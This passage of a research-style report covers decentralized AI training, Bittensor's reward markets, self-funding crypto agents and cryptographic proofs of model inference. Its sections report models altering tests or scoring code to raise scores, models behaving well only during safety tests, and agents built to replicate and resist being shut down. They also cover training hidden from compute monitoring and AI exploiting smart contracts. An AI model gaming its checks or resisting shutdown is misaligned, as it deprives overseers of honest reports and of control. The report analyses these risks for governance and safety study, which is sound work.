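| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 138 times |
| California's SB 53, a law on transparency | 10²⁶ | 208 times |

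Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest frontier models. It also found that the computing power used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

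The most recent runs don't fit that trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 about 16 months later, a growth rate of only about fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would never close. Two runs are a small sample, and a single large project could change the growth rate, but early growth is often fast because the first projects are small.

Epoch AI thinks slow connections won't stop much larger training runs, but it is less sure that anyone can gather enough chips. Templar's network had about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a frontier data centre. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough raw computing power to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in 100 days. Bitcoin's network cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a frontier model. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin,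 Epoch AI thinks decentralized networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

Frontier AI companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres, and some already train across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Such a run would help companies get around local electricity shortages, but it would not be hidden, because each site would still be enormous.

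### Could training escape the rules?

Many proposals for controlling AI assume that governments can find where developers train it. Decentralized training could undermine these proposals if a company secretly spread a training run over many small sites, or if a public network kept training after a government ordered it to stop.

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied secret distributed training. He concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could train models above every existing or proposed limit using clusters too small for any proposed monitoring rule to cover. His calculation relies on a simulation based mostly on experiments with at most 16 sites, and it assumes that the methods will still work with hundreds or thousands. He considers the general conclusion solid but the figures for the largest runs very uncertain. He also notes that training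 this way costs more, so developers have little reason to do it now. A strict government ban would give them a much stronger reason, which makes this a bigger problem for the treaty his institute drafted than for today's laws.

Public networks are a problem because there may be nobody who can switch them off. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines would coordinate among themselves and replace any that dropped out. No training network worked this way as of July 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, and the one that trained Covenant-72B didn't either. Its participants exchanged their changes to the model through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, which could presumably have interrupted the run. Buterin's soft pause could stop even a fully peer-to-peer network, but only if its chips had the necessary switch.

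The gap in scale is the main reason to think the problem is minor. Decentralized training can use scattered chips, but it still needs at least as many chips to train a large model as centralized training would, and usually more. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful. They also expect the largest companies to adopt any improvement in the method and stay ahead. A network that recruits strangers is also hard to keep secret. Prime Intellect let the public follow INTELLECT-1's progress online, and the participants in Covenant-72B had accounts on a public blockchain.

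How reassuring this is depends on whether only the very largest models are dangerous. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, an estimate that Rahman cites, and decentralized runs keep growing fivefold. Their effective scale would then grow 15-fold a year and close a 1,000-fold gap in about two and a half years. By then they would match the frontier models of 2025, but not the newer ones. If one of those 2025 models could help someone build a biological weapon, a decentralized model that matched it could too. For now, anyone who wants a capable model that nobody supervises can download one with open weights, which is far easier than training one. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training would matter more if companies stopped publishing such models.

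Ansari warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. Ansari attributes the strongest sceptical position to a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. Mueller's argument goes too far while training still depends on specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

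### Adapting the rules

Rahman rates six possible responses and recommends the first four in this table.

| Response | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limits on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
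| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A trusted server could check a registered chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Registries are particularly useful against decentralized training because developers need extra chips to make up for the computing power it wastes. But current chips don't have this feature, and many can't be upgraded, so the checks would miss a lot of hardware for years.

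Whistleblowers could help straight away. An illegal training run spread across hundreds of sites needs many more people than one at a single site, and any of them might report it. A US financial regulator already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. Rahman proposes similar rewards for reporting illegal training runs, but concedes that they would do little to expose a foreign government's project.

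The draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Rahman wants to add a memory limit, equal to the total memory of those 16 chips, because memory determines how large a model each site can hold. In one of his examples, this would raise the cost of evasion by about half. It would affect few other people, since ordinary research machines fall well below the limit. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. They would have to visit many sites at once, because a decentralized run can survive losing a few.

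Kryś and colleagues also propose that cloud companies verify their customers and share information, so that nobody could split a large training run among several providers unnoticed. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers the related problem of running finished models on scattered machines, and also falls back on controlling the chips.

These rules would apply to public networks as well as secret ones. Eight B200 chips have about as much computing power as 18 H100s, so the draft treaty would have required everyone who contributed to Covenant-72B to register. It would have allowed a training run of that size only under monitoring. A network could still accept any registered owner, but not anonymous contributors, and accepting them was what distinguished Templar from its rivals.

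### Why builders want models that no company can withdraw

A company that offers a model over the internet can change it, raise its price or cut people off. Nobody can recall an open-weights model once people have copied it, but its maker can keep the next one private, so builders of decentralized networks want the public to be able to train new models. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rising costs are concentrating AI in a few companies and states, which creates points of control that somebody could capture or misuse. They see open-source AI as the best counterweight, but say it lacks the computing power to match the leading labs. Gensyn, a company in the field, adds that researchers could share their discoveries freely if they didn't have to earn back the cost of training.

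Kryś and colleagues, who have no stake in these networks, see some of the same benefits. Models that many people own together could help individuals and smaller countries keep some economic and political power. People might also let a model learn from private data, such as records from their cars, if the data never left their machines.

The builders are optimistic about how far decentralized training can go. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical barrier, which fits Epoch AI's view of slow connections but doesn't address its doubts about the supply of chips. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, presents decentralized training as a third competitor alongside the United States and China. The gap in scale makes that comparison premature. Jaghouar and colleagues point to Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal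 computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. But Bitcoin's participants earn a currency that people want to buy, while a network that gives its models away needs another source of income.

Open models can also be trained on donated chips. In September 2026 Open Athena announced such a run in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the chips, and anyone can follow the training live. Only 23 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time, so the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. The public will get a larger model this way than any decentralized network has produced, but training another would depend on finding another donor.

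Decentralized networks are not yet free of that kind of dependence either. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor and called it "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over the network and suspending its token payments. Steeves denied this and said he had no power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Covenant-72B remained available because its weights were already public, but Bittensor lost the team that had organized its largest training run.

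## Token markets for AI and agents that hold their own money

Training Covenant-72B was one of many jobs people have done for tokens on Bittensor. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 "subnets" there in March 2026. Each is a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. Participants called miners do the work, others called validators score it, and a formula turns the scores into payments in Bittensor's token, TAO. Participants don't need a company to hire them, but if the scores don't reflect the quality of the work, the payments won't either.

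### Where the money comes from

Bittensor creates half a TAO every 12 seconds, which was worth about $1.2 million a day in March 2026. In each subnet, miners receive 41% of the payments, validators another 41%, and the owner, who wrote the subnet's rules, receives 18%.

Customers don't have to pay for any of this. People who already hold TAO pay indirectly, because every new token shrinks their share of the supply. Maymin's figures imply that the supply was growing by about 13% a year. The rewards are therefore worth something only as long as other people want to buy TAO.

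Until February 2025 the largest validators decided how much each subnet received. Now every subnet has its own token, and investors buy it by depositing TAO in a pool that a smart contract manages. The contract sets

price = TAO in the pool ÷ subnet tokens in the pool

and keeps the two amounts multiplied together constant. A deposit of 100 TAO raises the price by 21% if the pool held 1,000 TAO, but by only 2% if it held 10,000. At first, subnets with higher token prices received more of the new TAO. Since November 2025 a subnet's share has depended on how much TAO investors have recently put in, minus what they have taken out.

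Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, found that the tokens of small subnets outperformed those of large ones by about 1% a day on average. Much of this gap follows from the arithmetic of the pools. When Bittensor halved the rate at which it creates TAO in December 2025, the gap shrank from 1.17% to 0.51%, close to what would be expected from the arithmetic. A rising price is therefore weak evidence that a subnet does useful work, although a subnet's funding depends on investors buying its token.

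### How the reward rule clips scores

Within a subnet, each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the rule for combining the scores. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake were willing to give. It cuts any higher score down to that benchmark, then calculates

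miner's total = sum of (validator's stake × clipped score)

and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

Suppose a subnet has one good miner and one bad one, and validator C secretly owns the bad one.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for the good miner | Score for the bad miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9, clipped to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 35% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 1.0, clipped to 0.2 |

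Only C scored the bad miner above 0.2, and C holds a quarter of the stake, so the benchmark is 0.2. Clipping C's score to that level leaves the good miner with a total of 0.60 and the bad miner with 0.16, which cuts the bad miner's share of the pay from 36% to 21%. C still does some damage, because the rule lowers scores that are too high but doesn't raise C's unfair zero for the good miner.

The rule fails completely if C has most of the stake. If C holds 55%, A 25% and B 20%, the benchmark is 1.0 for the bad miner and zero for the good one. The software then clips the honest validators' scores for the good miner to zero, and the bad miner receives all the rewards.

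Validators earn money by building up a share in the miners they rate highly. A validator who backs a good miner early gains when others come to agree, and one who overrates a miner can lose part of that share. Bittensor ran simulations to see when honest validators would keep their influence against a group of cheaters. With 60% of the stake and consistent scores, they kept it only if honest miners supplied at least 60% of the useful work. That threshold rose to 73% when scores varied widely. Cheating is then harder to tell from ordinary disagreement, so the protection is weakest for work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

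### Who holds the stake

The assumption of an honest majority offers less assurance when very few people make up that majority. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined almost two years of records from all 64 subnets then active, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

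Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. Their data end the day before the February 2025 reform, so today's figures may differ. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own several and a large validator may hold stake for many small investors. But those investors don't set the scores, so the power to decide who gets paid was still concentrated.

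Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with a score for their performance (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. That conclusion is less certain than the concentration itself. The reward rule gives miners no credit for their own stake, and successful miners who save their earnings will build up a large stake, so high pay may cause high stake. The performance score also measures how far validators agreed about a miner, which isn't quite the same as the quality of the miner's work.

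Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2% to about 20%. But the data was recorded without a cap, when holders had no reason to evade one. Under a cap, a rich holder could split the money among many wallets, which is the same Sybil attack that quadratic funding is vulnerable to.

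Large investors also have power outside the scoring rule. During his dispute with Covenant AI, the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves confirmed that he had sold tokens in its subnets. According to The Block, he said his sales affected the subnets' payments in the same way as anyone else's would. If so, anyone with a large enough holding can cut a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves didn't answer the further charge that he effectively controls the three-person group whose signatures approve network upgrades.

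### Working to the score

Some miners and validators have found ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Seth Schilbe helped build a subnet that pays for AI shopping assistants. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* recounts that within weeks, the leading assistants weren't shopping at all. They matched the test questions to stored answers, which scored above 90%, and recorded only the word "Processing" as their reasoning.

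The organizers now use the public questions only to decide who qualifies, then test the qualifiers on new ones. A second AI model also checks whether each assistant really compared products and prices. Schilbe reports that in the first three rounds, assistants that did well on the public questions usually did well on the new ones. That is encouraging, but three rounds give cheaters little time to adapt. Miners could also train their assistants to write reasoning that convinces the checking model.

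Validators also found a shortcut, which was to read everyone else's published scores, work out the stake-weighted median and submit that. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, this used to pay better than honest testing, because validators earn more when they agree with the consensus, and a copier could predict the consensus better than any one tester. If every validator copied, there would be no independent judgement left to copy. Bittensor now lets subnet owners keep scores encrypted for a while, so that copiers have only old scores. This doesn't help if the ranking of miners rarely changes, because old scores are then nearly as good as new ones.

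AI safety researchers worry about the same problem in AI systems. Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to score well on something they can measure. "Reward hacking" means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluation group METR saw models alter the tests or the scoring code to get better results. Schilbe's miners were people following financial incentives, and their assistants cheated because people built them to, but in both cases a high score didn't guarantee that the designers got what they wanted.

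Bittensor has an advantage over a developer training a very capable AI because its failures are small and easy to recognize. Anyone can see whether a shopping assistant found the right speaker, and the organizers can run another round the next day. But people may not be able to judge the work of an AI that knows much more than they do. Human ratings can then teach a model to produce answers that look good, much as Bittensor's validators learned to give scores that others would agree with.

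### SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded in 2017, is closer to an ordinary market. Developers list AI services and customers pay for them in tokens. In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance with Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three agreed to merge their tokens into one, but Ocean Protocol left in October 2025.

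Goertzel helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" and was once director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Unlike Yudkowsky, he argues that the way to make such an AI safe is to have many people build and own it. No company or army will then be able to turn it to its own purposes, he argues, and it will learn from a wider range of human needs and values.

Shared ownership could protect people against a selfish owner, but only if the ownership is actually shared, and Bittensor's records show that a token doesn't guarantee this. Shared ownership offers much less protection against an AI with goals nobody intended. If the owners pay for the wrong measure, they will get the same result however many of them there are. Wider participation might help people notice a fault, but they would also need a way to withdraw the AI.

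Safety testing is difficult to arrange in such a market. A frontier lab can test a model before release and hold it back if the results are bad. In a token market, somebody has to write the test, pay for it, and have the authority to exclude a service that fails. Bittensor publishes its simulations of colluding validators with instructions for repeating them, but these test whether people can cheat the payment system, not whether an AI service is dangerous. A subnet owner could make safety part of the score, which would give miners a reason to look safe to the validators.

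### Why agents use crypto wallets

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a supplier and placing an order. Agents can be customers in these markets as well as products. Banks want to know who their customers are, and a program has no identity documents, but any person or program with the secret key to a crypto wallet can spend from it.

Agents also need a way to buy things from websites. One standard, x402, is named after the web's long-unused "402 Payment Required" message. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes the steps. An agent requests data or computing from a website, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request. The site checks the payment and delivers. Neither side needs an account with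 the other, which makes very small purchases practical but makes it harder to work out who is responsible for abuse. The crypto exchange Coinbase publishes software for x402, and Google has a payment standard for agents called AP2.

The proposed Ethereum standard ERC-8004 gives agents an identity and a reputation that they can carry from one service to another. But *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that blockchain records can't show whether an agent earned its good reputation or whether a malicious web page has tricked it. Hanson's old question of whose endorsements should count is just as hard to answer for endorsements of agents.

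In September 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network's development, started an AI team to make Ethereum the "preferred settlement and coordination layer" for AIs, according to ForkLog.

### Can they earn a living?

Most agents still depend on a person to pay their bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence, with agents harder to stop at each successive level.

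| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools, while a person pays | That person switches it off |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its own costs | The company hosting it shuts it down |
| 3 | Also sets up copies of itself elsewhere | Many hosts act together |
| 4 | Also changes its own methods and code | Many hosts act together and keep up with its changes |

An agent can reach the second level only if its expected income at least covers what it spends on running the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or at most 10 cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. A similar blogging agent might therefore just cover the cost of running that model, before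 its other expenses. One good week is little evidence that the business would last, especially if other agents can write the same posts.

Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure understates what agents can do now. Agents still have difficulty making money for months on end without a person to correct their mistakes. Few studies measure both their income and their costs.

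Some experiments have made more progress towards independent agents than towards profitable ones. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, whose agents have their own wallets and social media accounts and pay for their own use of AI models. The agents run on trusted hardware, which protects a computation even from the owner of the machine. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an agent that he said could cover its own costs, improve itself and make copies of itself without a human. Each agent slows down as its money runs low and stops when it has none. The announcement describes what Wen built the software to do but doesn't show that it can support itself, and Wu Shuo Blockchain quotes an AI executive who doubts that agents are reliable enough to do so.

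### Why such an agent would be hard to stop

A blockchain will keep a wallet open whatever its owner does, and nobody can withdraw a smart contract unless its code allows it. In 2016 a hacker drained The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and Ethereum's users reversed the theft only by moving to a new version of the record, which some of them refused to accept. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) combines this permanence with trusted hardware, in which an agent can create and keep its own keys so that even the person who launched it can't take its money. The paper notes that people would set up such agents to earn money, and describes hypothetical agents that keep operating after their owners have died.

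An agent might also resist being stopped even if nobody told it to, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Buterin gives it as the reason he fears superintelligence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls programs that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents" and considers the possible harm severe. It also reports that the models tested so far could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to new computers, but not the whole process. Proving their identity was a particular obstacle, so services that don't ask for identification remove one of the remaining barriers.

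"Unstoppable" is too strong a word for these agents. A blockchain can hold an agent's money, but a large model has to run on chips in somebody's building. Hardware that people say nobody controls usually has many owners. Each owner can switch off their own machines, but it is hard to get enough of them to do so at once. Registering AI chips would make that easier. Legal liability would be less useful, because there may be no user left to sue if the person who launched an agent has died or disappeared.

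Money also gives people some control over these agents. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their profits, since few people will build an agent that gives them nothing. A developer who shares the wallet can stop the agent from growing by withdrawing the money. The most dangerous design, in which every copy keeps all its earnings, is also the least attractive to investors, although someone might still release it as an experiment.

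### Buterin and the agent builders

Buterin answered Wen's announcement on 19 February 2026 with "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs", which means letting an AI do more before a person sees the results and can correct it. He wrote that this currently produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it means "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*.

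He had made a milder version of the complaint in August 2025. According to Coinspeaker, he said that developers try to make AI as "agentic" as possible, even though more chances for human input give better results. He calls the human-guided tools he prefers "mecha suits for the human mind". In his view, Ethereum exists to free people, and giving something else autonomy doesn't achieve that.

Buterin also mocked the idea that Automaton was sovereign, because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But that reliance is a safeguard against the danger in his main objection, since either company could cut the agent off. If Wen replaced their models with open-weights ones running on scattered machines, he would answer Buterin's complaint about centralization but make the danger worse.

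Wen argues in his manifesto that AIs will soon far outnumber people online, so the internet needs to be rebuilt for them. His software records every change an agent makes to itself, limits how fast it can change, and includes a rule against harming humans that the agent isn't allowed to edit. According to Wu Shuo Blockchain, the crypto media company Bankless acknowledged risks but thought it worth building the payment systems and finding the limits of such agents in a controlled setting.

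Controlled tests are a reasonable way to check whether the safeguards work, and Wu Shuo Blockchain calls for outside experts to audit them. But an agent has to deal with real customers to show that it can support itself, so the most important test can't stay in the laboratory for long. A rule against harm also works only if the model can recognize harm, which is part of the alignment problem. And an agent that stops when its money runs out has a strong incentive to do whatever pays, even if nobody wanted that result, as on Schilbe's shopping subnet.

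## Cryptography as a means of checking AI systems

People who buy AI work from strangers usually can't tell which model did it. A provider could advertise a large model and run a small one, or cut answers short to save money. Regulators who have tested a model face a similar problem when they want to know whether the public is getting the same version. Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware, which blockchain developers already use, could help. Both depend on cryptography, and in late 2026 AI companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of it.

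### Proving which model gave an answer

The provider first commits to a model. It splits the weights into pieces, computes a digital fingerprint of each piece, and then fingerprints the fingerprints until one short number is left, which it publishes. Changing any weight would change the number, so the provider can't quietly switch to another model.

The model's arithmetic must also have exactly one right result. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests a chip handles at once. These differences can change a word, which can alter everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weights model, this version's first choice for the next word fragment differs from the original's in about one case in seven. For two newer models, the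 whole-number versions scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

The provider then proves that it did the arithmetic correctly. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

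A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes three million steps. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When the random numbers come from a range of about two billion, as they do in Sable's basic arithmetic, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Full proof systems extend this idea to the model's other steps and let the checker work without the matrices. The provider has to commit to its intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, or it could tailor a false result to them.

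The checker needs only the published fingerprint, the prompt, the answer and the proof. For a text of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), a Sable proof is about 141 megabytes, and one core of an ordinary processor can check it in 19 seconds.

Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but one published commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by adding fresh randomness to every proof. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

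### How long the proofs take

The table combines figures from Solberg, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The developers used different hardware, so the figures give only a rough idea of progress.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | VGG-16, which classifies images | 15 million | 88 seconds |
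| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per word fragment |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 word fragments |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, with 16 billion in use at a time | About 9 seconds per 1,024 word fragments, in batches of 24 |

FlashProve's figure looks the most impressive, but by default each of its proofs checks only one word fragment of the reply, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that models often make between likely words, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

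Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 word fragments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls such systems early-stage infrastructure that can't yet replace ordinary ways of serving a model. Customers could instead ask for proofs of a random 1% of answers. A provider that cheated on 500 answers would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected, but the proofs would still add 40 to 50% to its computing.

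*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that takes much less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the model's computation, then reveals only the values along a few random paths through the network. Committing takes about six milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But the provider has to reveal some of the weights, and a small change outside those paths could go unnoticed.

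### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware avoids most of this extra computation. As a machine starts up, a protected chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. It signs the fingerprints with a key that only the chip holds and that its manufacturer vouches for. A customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of approved software, and only then sends data. The model runs at close to normal speed because nobody has to prove each multiplication.

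According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published an early sketch in June 2025 of a scheme in which a separate server holds the keys and releases them only to a machine whose fingerprints match.

Everyone who relies on this has to trust the chip maker. A thief or government that obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could make a fake machine look genuine. Nvidia says the protection on its H100 chips doesn't cover "sophisticated physical attacks". Such attacks may not worry somebody renting a cloud server, but they matter a great deal in a treaty between rival states that keep their own chips. Inspectors could demand zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of the work, which would catch some false reports from a compromised chip.

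Neither tool shows that a model is safe or that its goals are good. If a model had learned to put hidden flaws into the code it writes for certain customers, a valid proof would confirm only that the model wrote the code. A lab could also prove that its model passed a particular safety test, but a model that recognized the test might behave well only during it.

### What people could use them for

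The most direct use is auditing a secret model. An auditor tests the model, the lab publishes the model's fingerprint, and later answers come with evidence that the same model produced them. At present a company can mostly offer an auditor only its logs, and according to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log requests to a model unless the customer turns logging on. Anthropic's work on FlashProve shows that at least one frontier lab is interested in providing better evidence than logs.

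AI safety researchers also want to verify compliance with international agreements. A country might prove that a data centre had run only permitted training, without giving its rivals the model. But proofs of training are less advanced than proofs of answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and for the largest, a proof for a sample of 512 word fragments takes 131 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a training run on a trillion word fragments, so inspectors would have to check random samples. A proof also covers only the training that a country declares, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

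Other researchers want to let people use AI without showing their questions to a company. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, designed a way for a phone to run an open-weights model on an outside server, keep the question private and check the answer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that methods for hiding a customer's data can also verify answers with less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. These methods slow the model down considerably, so they make the most sense for people who want the privacy anyway.

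Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an account belongs to a real person. An issuer checks each person once and adds a code for them to a public list. The person can later prove that they hold the secret behind one of the codes without revealing which one. Their software combines the secret with the website's name to make a tag. A second account on the same site would produce the same tag, so the site could reject it. Other sites would see different tags and couldn't link the accounts. This would make Sybil attacks on quadratic funding much harder. But everyone has to trust the issuer not to invent people, and someone could still rent their secret to a spammer or an AI agent.

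The two communities have collaborated on some of this work. Zoë Hitzig, who designed quadratic funding with Buterin and Glen Weyl, was a lead author of a 2024 paper on proof of personhood with Steven Adler, then at OpenAI. Ian Miers, a co-inventor of the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash, wrote the paper on private outsourcing with two Google researchers. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in the 1980s to promote nanotechnology, includes cryptography and security in its AI safety grants. Safety researchers have put more effort into audits and treaties, while people in crypto care more about private use and personhood.

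### AI agents and smart contracts

AI is also a threat to crypto. Smart contracts are unusually exposed because anyone can read them on the blockchain, they hold money directly, and no bank can reverse a theft.

In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the MATS training programme reported how well AI agents could exploit such contracts in a simulation. They used 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money. Some models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened later. Three models took $4.6 million in simulated money from those contracts.

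The researchers also had two models search 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth a total of $3,694. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. AI has since become much cheaper and more capable, so this is a low estimate of the danger today.

Developers can check new contracts with the same models, but that doesn't help with contracts already in use that nobody can change. An attacker can return to those every time a better model comes out.

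Formal verification offers stronger protection than a search for bugs, because a proof covers every possible input rather than only the cases somebody thought to test. The developer states exactly what must always be true, for example that a contract never pays out more than people have put in. The developer or an AI then writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step.

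But a proof guarantees only the statement it proves, and the developer may have left something out of that statement. A proof may also cover only part of a system. FlashProve's developers, for example, proved in Lean that their method is sound, but they only tested the software that implements it. Proofs about smart contracts also usually assume that the cryptography is secure, so a contract proven to pay only the owner of a certain key would still pay a thief who could forge that owner's signature.

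### What the labs found

Most digital signatures and secure connections rely on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard for any ordinary computer. Many use elliptic curves, equations whose solutions are easy to combine but very hard to trace back. A large quantum computer could break these, so standards agencies have prepared "post-quantum" replacements. Several are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that elliptic-curve or lattice problems are hard. In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption. A month later, Buterin singled out lattices as a worry, according to Ishtiaque.

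On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices that its unreleased models had found. The main one is a new attack for quantum computers, which don't yet exist at anything like the necessary scale. The number of steps grows roughly as

steps ≈ n^(p(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each component of the lattice, k is the number of components and p(k) is a polynomial in k. With k fixed, the attack's cost grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as n increases. However, the US standards keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, put the cost of breaking even the smallest versions at far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Older attacks are much cheaper and still hopeless. Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for lattices without this special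 structure.

CIRG expected the attack to improve but advised people to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break today's systems far more easily. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also each found weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet, and had reported them privately to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum systems. Three days later, the two companies said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected systems or said whether the findings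 weakened them or broke them completely.

### The dispute over disclosure

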